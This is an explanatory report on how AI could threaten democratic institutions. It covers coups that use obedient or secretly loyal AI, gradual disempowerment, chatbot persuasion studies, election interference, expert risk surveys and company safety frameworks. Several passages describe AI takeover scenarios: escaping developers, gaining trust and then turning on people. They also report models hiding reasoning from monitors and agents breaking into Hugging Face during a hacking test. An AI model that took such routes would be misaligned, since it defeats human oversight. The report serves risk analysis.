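
### Seizing power with fewer helpers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, starts from the fact that nobody can seize a country alone. Soldiers, police and officials have to carry out the orders, and they may refuse. In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many soldiers were reluctant to use force, and 190 members got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon lifted it within about six hours of declaring it.

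Davidson and his co-authors argue that AI able to do the work of these people would weaken this protection in three ways:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey only the head of state.
- People who build AI could secretly train it to be loyal to them, and the loyalty could go unnoticed when an army or government adopts the system.
- A few people in a company or government could keep the most capable AI to themselves and gain a huge advantage in planning, weapons design, persuasion and hacking.

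They then describe how such a group might take power. It could gain control of an army that relies on AI, or build an armed force of its own. An elected leader could also use AI to dismantle the checks on the government step by step. A group could gain control of military systems by hacking them, but also through a hidden loyalty or a badly designed chain of command.

An example with invented numbers shows why needing fewer helpers matters so much. Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of 20 commanders, each of whom will obey with probability 0.8. If they decide independently, all 20 obey with probability

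0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012, or about 1%.

If AI cuts the number of commanders to three, the coup's chance of success rises to 51%. The example is simplified, because real commanders watch one another, so one refusal can spread, and so can a belief that the coup has already succeeded. It still shows why AI that replaces people could add more danger here than AI that finds software flaws.

No coup has yet relied on AI in this way. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne have counted nearly 500 coup attempts since 1950, about half of them successful. But hardly any of the successful ones took place in rich, long-established democracies, where power is spread among courts, parliaments, regional governments and rival security services. Generals also have a reason to reject weapons that obey only the president, because such weapons would reduce their own power.

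But all these checks depend on people whose cooperation the ruler needs. A court ruling has little force if the systems that carry out government orders don't follow it. Governments might also adopt military AI hastily to keep up with a rival, as Dubber and Lazar fear they will with cyber agents. Davidson and his co-authors recommend testing AI for hidden loyalties, giving several bodies access to the most capable systems, and buying military AI from more than one supplier. The danger therefore depends heavily on decisions that governments have yet to make, so any estimate of its probability is a guess.

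A plotter who replaced people with AI would also have few people left to check that the AI was still obedient. A human's attempt to seize power could therefore end with an AI system in power.

### Losing influence without a plot

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a catastrophe that nobody plans. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people vote and choose what to buy, and because these systems need human work and thought. Companies need people as workers and customers, and governments need them as taxpayers. About 60% of American output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output.

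If AI does most of the work, the second reason disappears and the first becomes weaker. People without wages have less to spend, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies can't easily opt out, because one that keeps people in charge may lose to faster competitors that don't. The winners can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for the state to protect human workers.

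In the milder version, people become richer while their share of economic power shrinks, so the loss is easy to miss. In the worst version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues count a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe even if living standards do not fall.

This kind of harm fits badly with laws about catastrophic risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models it as an accumulation of smaller disruptions involving many AI systems, with no single agent or defining event, whereas California's law requires a single incident. In this model, much of the protection comes after AI has spread, from how society integrates it and whether people can still meet their needs, and patching software would not help with either.

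So far the evidence is mostly theoretical. Labour's share of American output has stayed near 60% for over a century, through several waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, so people could move to harder ones, whereas AI may compete for the harder ones too. A large and lasting fall in labour's share would support their view. Oil states offer a partial comparison, because governments that live on oil money instead of taxes have tended to be less democratic. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one.

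*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and another like it, points out that both assume technology advances without interruption while people steadily lose influence. But people who are losing their jobs can strike, vote and change the law long before they become powerless. In 2023, for instance, Polish voters removed a government that had spent eight years weakening the independence of the courts.

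Slow harm gives people more chances to correct it than a worm that spreads in hours, but they have to correct it through the same institutions it weakens. Restoring the Polish courts has been slow and contentious, even though Poland still had competitive elections and has a new government. This makes the case for acting early stronger than the gradual pace suggests, but it doesn't prove that people will fail to act.

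### Can chatbots change enough minds?

Mass persuasion would be a more direct attack on institutions, and researchers have tested it far more thoroughly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The typical persuasive conversation moved their ratings by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model and methods would move ratings by 15.9 points.

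In these results, adapting the argument to the individual added less than one point, so an attacker gains little from collecting personal data. With special training, a small open model became at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, so a government or company that controls the leading models would not be the only one with persuasive AI.

About 30% of the factual claims made by the most persuasive combination were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But instructing a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The false claims look more like a by-product of making many claims than the reason people changed their minds.

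In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI-written content could be as effective as human writing in experiments. Later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI beat 56 elite debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. In the 2024 phishing test, AI had matched human experts but not beaten them. A long conversation probably gives AI more chance to benefit from its speed than a single email does.

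Most of the persuasive effect wore off. In the 2025 experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the contest with experts, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. A single conversation with an AI can thus have a small effect for most of a year, but anyone who wanted a large shift on election day would have to reach people shortly beforehand or many times.

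Opinions also matter less than actions if the aim is to disrupt an institution. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that asked 14,779 British adults to consider signing real petitions. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on behaviour was concentrated among people who already agreed with the cause.

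This suggests that AI may be better at mobilising supporters than the opinion studies imply. A committed minority is enough to form a crowd that tries to stop a parliament from meeting. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries no risk, so the experiment provides little evidence about violence or other acts that demand more effort or risk.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

All these people were in paid studies that gave them a persuasive conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, let people get used to it for four weeks, then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot argued against each person's existing view of universal basic income,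 a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. In the other groups it behaved normally, and at the end some of those people had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support, as if in a vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

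The hidden version had little effect partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. People who did encounter the arguments were still moved much less than those in the open conversation, probably because a brief remark persuades less than a sustained discussion.

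The estimate of one percentage point is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. Some elections are so close that a much smaller shift could change the result. In 2000, 537 votes in Florida decided the US presidency, less than 0.01% of the votes cast there. But a company would not know in advance which election would be that close. It would also push everyone toward the same side, including people who already supported it, so it would have fewer people to convert than the chatbot in the experiment, which argued against each person's own view.

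Participants also rated the chatbot as more biased than the normal version and were less willing to keep using it. In May 2025, users quickly noticed when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Velez and colleagues argue that outside auditors could detect hidden persuasion by testing a chatbot's answers. Both safeguards depend on people being able to switch to another chatbot and auditors being able to publish what they find, so they would be less effective against a government that allowed only one chatbot.

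### What real campaigns have achieved

AI did not visibly decide the American midterm elections of November 2026, although campaigns used it heavily. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that this was more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 cycle and that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. The Republicans then lost heavily. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) notes that James Talarico, a Democrat who was one of the most frequent targets of deepfakes, won his Senate race in Texas.

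This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, because nobody knows how the parties would have done without the ads. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns are still learning how to use AI. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) also concludes that fundamental questions about AI's effectiveness remain open.

Foreign operations got past some of the defences. On 20 October a video linked to Russia falsely accused Talarico of misconduct. *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (Council on Foreign Relations) reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's claims, and warns that this could make them seem more credible than a social media post would. That month OpenAI also reported stopping an Iranian attempt to get small and medium-sized outlets to run almost 100 invented news stories under the names of seven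 made-up journalists. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a researcher who says the stories were convincing enough for legitimate outlets to publish them.

Estimates of how often chatbots spread such material depend on the questions asked. In March 2025 the company NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated falsehoods from a Russian network of websites in 33% of its tests. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues later found a rate of 5% across four chatbots. They suggested that chatbots repeat these falsehoods mainly on subjects that reliable sources have written little about.

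In CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026), experts suggest that the real harm may be deeper divisions and lost trust. This is plausible but hard to measure. Open Measures monitored online communities for *After the Vote* and found that the results of the vote heightened tensions but did not set off disruptive activity.

Romania's 2024 presidential election is an example of how much harm mistrust can do. In December 2024 the constitutional court annulled the first round after intelligence reports of a coordinated TikTok campaign for Călin Georgescu, who had come first. This check on the election worked in the sense that the court acted and the country voted again, electing Nicușor Dan in May 2025. But the court cancelled millions of valid votes, and the public evidence does not establish how many of them the campaign had changed. Letting the result stand would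 have left many people doubting it, while annulling it gave others a reason to doubt the court, so an attacker who wanted to damage trust could gain from either decision.

### When hackers attack institutions

Many attacks on institutions include a computer break-in. Russian military intelligence stole emails from the Democratic Party and from Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, John Podesta, before the 2016 US election, and arranged their publication. The intruders got into Podesta's account with a phishing message. Researchers still disagree about whether the leaks affected the result.

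Hackers can also try to discredit an election without changing any votes. During Ukraine's 2014 presidential election, hackers broke into the election commission's computers and planted malware that would have displayed a false winner on its website. Officials removed the malware shortly before the results were due, but Russian state television broadcast the false result anyway.

Changing the outcome of a large election is much harder than making people doubt it. About 10,000 local offices run American elections, and nearly all votes leave a paper record that officials can recount. An attacker might have to tamper with systems in many places and survive the recounts to alter a national result, but proving a single break-in might be enough to discredit it. Rapid discovery of flaws could therefore harm trust in elections even if officials patched every one before anyone exploited it, since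 a losing candidate can cite an unused flaw as evidence of fraud.

Break-ins could also help someone seize power. If one company supplies the AI for a whole army, an intruder who exploits a flaw in its systems could gain control of forces that would otherwise have needed thousands of people's consent. Intruders could also steal an advanced model and gain capabilities that its developer had withheld from them. In both cases, the flaw is useful because one system already holds so much power. Buying from several suppliers would reduce that concentration whether or not anyone found the flaw.

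### How might an AI system take control?

Published accounts of AI systems seizing power for themselves differ in how much weight they give hacking. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 account, an AI gains power mainly by inventing powerful technology, which people unknowingly help it make. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists hacking as one of six abilities that could give an AI a decisive advantage, along with strategic planning, social manipulation, technological research, economic productivity and improving its own intelligence. Joe Carlsmith's 2022 analysis of power-seeking AI includes hacking and manipulation among many possible methods and does not depend on any one of them.

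Some recent accounts put more weight on authority that people hand over willingly. In the darker ending of *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, companies and governments give AI systems more and more responsibility because they are useful and seem trustworthy. The AI turns on people only once it no longer needs them. Persuasion helps it win their trust, and it has little reason to break into systems that people have already invited it to run. Kulveit and colleagues go further and describe a scenario that requires no coordinated attempt to take power.

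Hacking matters most early in these scenarios, when an AI has little authority and needs to escape its developer or obtain computing power. OpenAI's models have already shown that AI can hack, by succeeding against the Zero Energy network. The persuasion experiments are evidence for the second route, though an AI working in secret might face the same difficulty as the chatbot in the study by Velez and colleagues. An AI needs no special skill in deception if people give it authority for ordinary commercial or military reasons.

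### What would remain if software had no flaws?

Most of these dangers would remain even if every program worked as its owner intended. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each scenario depends on software flaws.

| Scenario | What flaws add | Danger without flaws |
|---|---|---|
| A leader replaces soldiers and officials with obedient AI | Almost nothing | Unchanged |
| Developers hide a loyalty in AI that they supply | Little | Almost unchanged |
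| A group hacks an army's AI systems | A way in | Much lower, though insiders and stolen passwords remain |
| People gradually lose influence to AI | Nothing | Unchanged |
| A company or state uses chatbots for mass persuasion | Almost nothing | Unchanged |
| Hackers steal and publish secrets | One way in among several | Somewhat lower |
| Attackers discredit an election | A real break-in or flaw to point to | Lower, though false claims remain |
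| An AI system escapes and seizes control | A fast way to spread | Lower, though persuasion and delegated authority remain |

A hidden loyalty remains in this table because the program is doing what its makers secretly intended, which is not a flaw in the usual sense. A search for programming errors might not reveal the loyalty.

Even so, a small share of a very large harm can matter. If the country with a $1 trillion economy had a 0.4% chance each year of losing its democracy, at a cost of $2.5 trillion, its expected loss would be $10 billion a year. If removing every software flaw would cut that chance by a tenth, flaws would account for $1 billion of that yearly loss, about as much as worms have cost the whole world in an average year since 2009. The 0.4% and the tenth are invented, and no study has measured either. If the true share were a hundredth, flaws would account for $100 million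 a year.

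## How do experts and AI companies rank these threats?

In a survey of 272 AI experts, weapons and cyberattacks ranked slightly above concentration of power as a likely cause of catastrophe, but the gap is too small to mean much. AI companies do not agree on a ranking either. OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat hacking as one of the most severe dangers from their models, while Anthropic's safety policy has no threshold for it. Biological weapons usually rank above both hacking and software flaws when people compare possible deaths.

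### The survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts estimated how much harm each of 24 kinds of AI risk would do in the next five years. The top level of harm, catastrophic, meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion of financial loss or comparable damage to society, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

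The table shows the five risks that the experts rated most severe on average.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without new safeguards (95% interval) | Chance with practical safeguards | Share of experts naming it among their top three concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% | 26.8% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% | 23.5% |
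| Competition between AI developers | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% | Not among the five most chosen |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% | Not among the five most chosen |

"Without new safeguards" means companies and governments carry on as they do now. "Practical safeguards" means cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers described these safeguards only briefly, so the experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

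Weapons and cyberattacks rank three percentage points above concentrated power without safeguards, and about one point above it with them. One expert called the concentration of power perhaps the most stubborn risk, because the organisations that develop AI are often the ones best placed to profit from it. Technical protections do little to address this problem.

### Why the survey does not settle the ranking

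Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the figures come from different groups of experts. If the groups were fully independent and their true averages were equal, chance would produce a gap of three points or more about half the time. The eight-point gap between weapons and false information is harder to attribute to chance, which would produce one that large only about 4% of the time. Specialists may also take their own subject more seriously than outsiders do.

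All the experts answered the question about their top three concerns, and weapons and cyberattacks again ranked first, followed by concentrated power. But rankings by top concern and by severity can differ widely: overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the top concerns and only 20th in severity.

The survey's broad categories are a bigger problem than its statistics. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes biological, chemical, nuclear and autonomous weapons, and the survey does not show how much of the 21% comes from hacking. If hacking made up a third of that, it would account for 7%, well below the figure for false information. The survey also doesn't separate software flaws from stolen passwords or deceived employees, so it cannot show how much AI-discovered flaws add to the risk.

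Attacks on institutions fall under several categories. "False information" covers only errors that AI spreads by accident, while deliberate propaganda belongs to "disinformation and influence". Of the experts, 22.1% named disinformation and influence as a top concern, and 21.6% named the loss of a shared sense of reality. One expert could choose both, so these shares can't be added. "Concentration of power" covers unfair distribution of wealth as well as control by a few people, so it is much broader than the coups that Davidson and his co-authors describe.

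The scale also treats very different harms as equal. A worm that cost $150 billion, GovAI's rough upper limit, would count as catastrophic even if nobody died. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would count as no worse, although Saeri and colleagues suggest that its harm might be closer to that of 100 million deaths than 1 million. A $50 billion worm would fit no level on the scale, because the level below catastrophic stops at $10 billion of loss and $50 billion is too little to count as catastrophic.

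The probabilities are probably too high to take literally. Without new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If these were separate and independent events, the chance of at least one would be at least

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85, or 85%.

The researchers warn against combining the survey's figures, since the same disaster could count under several headings. They describe the figures as a summary of what experts believe rather than calibrated forecasts.

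### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower probabilities, partly because their questions cover far larger disasters. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament defined a catastrophe as killing at least a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, compared with 1 million in the Delphi survey. According to Saeri and colleagues, tournament estimates for such a catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, at most a sixtieth of the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks.

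Estimates also depend on who is asked. Experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, while people with excellent forecasting records put it at about 0.4%. The tournament asked separately about AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens, but not about cyberattacks, probably because few people think a cyberattack alone could kill a tenth of humanity.

The median forecaster in GovAI's survey on worms put the chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion in 2026 at about 5%. If that chance held for five years, the chance of at least one such worm over that period would be about 23%. The Delphi experts gave almost the same probability to a disaster at least ten times as costly, though that disaster could involve any kind of weapon. Even allowing for the broader category, they seem to have been more pessimistic than the forecasters.

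### What the companies' policies cover

Leading AI companies publish policies that list the dangerous abilities they test for and the protections each ability requires. The table compares three of these policies, including the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's.

| Danger | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | No threshold |
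| Manipulation of public opinion | Only in its framework for legal compliance | Yes | No threshold |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI tracks a danger in its Preparedness Framework only if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible path to harm and a way to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, impossible to cause with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irreparable. Hacking fits these conditions well, because researchers can test whether a model writes a working exploit. Slow damage to courts or elections is hard to measure and often repairable, so it could fail two of the conditions however serious it was.

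OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework, from 2023, but dropped the category in 2025. Its newer framework for legal compliance covers election interference and other harmful manipulation, but does not yet set levels for measuring them. OpenAI thinks watching how people use a model after release works better than testing it beforehand. Neither framework has a category for a few people using AI to seize power.

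A model reaches Google DeepMind's cyber threshold if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add to the expected harm on a severe scale. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compared its members' cyber thresholds and found that nearly all treat the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major step. Most focus on how AI would help people with little skill, and include little about expert attackers, who could do the most harm. The focus on less skilled people fits GovAI's view that the main danger of AI-made exploits is that they would reach many people who could not make them before.

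The Forum's comparison also lists a cyber threshold for Anthropic, but the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, does not have one. Its four thresholds cover:

- help with known biological or chemical weapons;
- help with new ones;
- AI systems that people trust with sensitive work and that could sabotage it;
- AI that automates research, or greatly speeds it up, in fields such as weapons and AI itself.

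Anthropic lists the thresholds without explaining why it left out hacking. One possible reason is that the policy sets a very high bar for a catastrophe, which it describes as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Few cyberattacks would come close to that. Anthropic also says the policy does not cover every important risk, and that its rules for users address some of the others.

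In practice, Anthropic has treated hacking as a serious danger, keeping Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of what people could do by misusing it. The LessWrong post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think* quotes the company as saying that this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", so a ranking of threats based on the policy alone would miss the danger that prompted it. When Anthropic later released a more capable model, it blocked high-risk biology and hacking tasks in the public version, Fable 5, and gave the unrestricted version, Mythos 5, to a few trusted partners.

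Anthropic's policy goes further than OpenAI's on one danger to institutions. Anthropic recommends that a company whose AI can automate research show that malicious staff, including the chief executive, could not use the AI to cause a catastrophe. It presents this as advice for the whole industry and says it cannot promise to follow the advice alone.

These policies are therefore poor evidence of how the threats rank. They list dangers that a company can test for in its models and reduce by restricting access. A company has much less control over whether a government replaces its officials with AI, and less reason to cover that risk in a safety policy.

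### What OpenAI's "Critical" rating means

OpenAI gives a model its top cyber rating, "Critical", if it can, without human help, find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and write working exploits for them. A model also gets the rating if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Because either ability is enough, a model could be rated Critical without removing the bottleneck that matters most for a particular disaster.

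OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could no longer rule out the "Critical" level for Astra. OpenAI's earlier models had reached only "High", one level lower. The company confirmed the "Critical" rating on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the company's experts gave the model a goal and the usual research tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser and had a working exploit after 29 hours. That version lacked some of the browser's normal protections, but Astra adapted the exploit to the official release in another 12 hours. It also exploited the core of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws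 to the makers and did not name the products publicly.

Other results were less clear. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of writing exploits, but OpenAI thinks the score may be too high because the model had probably seen some of the flaws in its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and succeeded by recalling a different one. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 harder tasks involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra solved none of the seven most difficult tasks, and Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets.

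That last finding seems to conflict with a rating that requires success against "many hardened" systems. Whether it does depends on what counts as hardened, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that companies have not agreed on a standard for good protection. OpenAI's own experiments are strong evidence that Astra can break some well-protected software, but the system card describes only two such targets in detail. The AI Security Institute's later tests on a simulated company network support the rating.

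The framework requires OpenAI to stop developing a "Critical" model until it has specified strong enough safeguards. In August the company paused work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules. It had already stopped part of its training for two weeks after another incident, in which its AI agents, during a hacking test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August, once it had met the new requirements.

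OpenAI released Astra publicly despite the rating. It at first limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests written to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters should stop some of the rest. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company monitors all public use of Astra in which the model can operate tools. But it reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at hiding its reasoning from monitors when testers tell it to.

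OpenAI's leaders decide whether the safeguards are good enough, after advice from an internal group. Their decision to release Astra therefore shows that they considered the remaining risk acceptable, but an outsider with the same evidence might disagree. The company considered three disasters: an exploit that could power a worm, an attack on critical infrastructure, and a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. The third could cause much less damage than the "hundreds of billions" in the framework's definition of severe harm.

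### Are biological weapons a greater danger?

OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" for hacking but only "High" for biological and chemical weapons. The levels measure different things in each field, so the higher rating for hacking does not mean that OpenAI considers it the greater danger. A model is "High" in biology if it can help someone with basic training make a known threat. It is "Critical" if it can help an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or can do all the work of making a threat without human help.

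OpenAI describes greater possible harm from biology than from hacking. It warns that a model rated "Critical" in biology could lead to "millions of deaths", with few defences available. It warns that a model rated "Critical" in hacking could lead to a catastrophe through military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own systems, but gives no number of deaths. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons refers to events at least as bad as Covid-19.

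One reason to rank biology higher is that Covid-19 killed millions of people within two years, while no known cyberattack has killed even a thousand. A pathogen can spread between people as a worm spreads between computers, but deaths can't be reversed the way lost data can be restored from a backup. Software makers can often write an urgent patch within weeks, whereas even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed exceptionally fast, took almost a year.

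Some of these threats differ so much in scale that their relative probability hardly matters. If an engineered pandemic would kill 5 million people and a very bad cyberattack would kill 500, the pandemic has the higher expected death toll unless the cyberattack is more than 10,000 times as likely. The financial gap is smaller, but a $10 billion worm would still have to be almost 1,400 times as likely as a pandemic that cost as much as Covid-19 to have the same expected cost.

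The case for ranking cyberattacks higher is that they happen all the time, while deliberate biological attacks are rare and have killed few people. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five Americans. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. A biological attacker needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill, and may infect their own side, whereas a hacker needs little more than a computer. Applying Halstead's argument from past attacks to both fields makes deliberate biological attacks look even less alarming than cyberattacks.

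The main reason to reject that conclusion is that natural pandemics have killed millions of people, and no computer failure has been as harmful. The closest is the CrowdStrike outage, an accident that cost billions of dollars rather than trillions. But natural pandemics are not evidence that a terrorist could make such a pathogen.

AI may now be reducing the shortage of skill. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 56% on a test of troubleshooting virus experiments, on which 36 expert virologists averaged 22%. OpenAI did not rate Astra "Critical" because it fell short of the company's provisional thresholds on all four current tests related to the design of biological agents, three of which are new. Good written answers do not guarantee success in a laboratory. OpenAI suspects hands-on skill is one of the main bottlenecks, and it calls even the "High" rating a precaution.

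The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped with GovAI's worm survey, asked biosecurity experts about human-caused epidemics in a 2025 study. The median expert put the yearly chance of one killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a virology test. That increase of 1.2 percentage points amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. In GovAI's survey, the corresponding advance in hacking raised the median expert's estimate of the chance of a $10 billion worm by about 29 percentage points. That is a much larger increase, but for a disaster that might kill very few people.

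The two dangers are also connected. Anthropic's recommendations on biological weapons include protecting AI models from theft, because a thief could use a stolen model without its safeguards. A software flaw at an AI company could therefore increase the danger from biological weapons, and a ranking that treats the two dangers as separate would not account for this.

### Who changed their minds after Mythos?

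After Mythos Preview, Anthropic changed how it releases models but not which dangers its policy covers. Anthropic's (2026) policy log lists new versions on 29 April, three weeks after the company announced the model, and on 26 May. The first dealt mainly with outside review, and the second revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The version of 8 July still had no cyber threshold. Anthropic later assessed Claude Opus 5.5 against the policy's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for autonomy.

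When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents during hacking tests. Those incidents changed its view of how models might behave, not its view of how much damage criminals could do with newly found flaws.

OpenAI's view of AI hacking changed more visibly, but it changed because of Astra and the Hugging Face incident. In August the company said it needed a broader approach to safety than its existing framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of that framework dates from 2023, when its highest thresholds were still hypothetical.

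Halstead, who took a relaxed view in 2025, has since changed his mind more about what AI can do than about how much damage would follow. In July 2026, he and Righetti expected the extra damage from AI-made elite exploits, through a first major worm, to be at most 2% of what cybercrime already costs.

The Delphi panel and the respondents to GovAI's worm survey all answered before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the two expert surveys can't show whether most specialists have since changed their minds.
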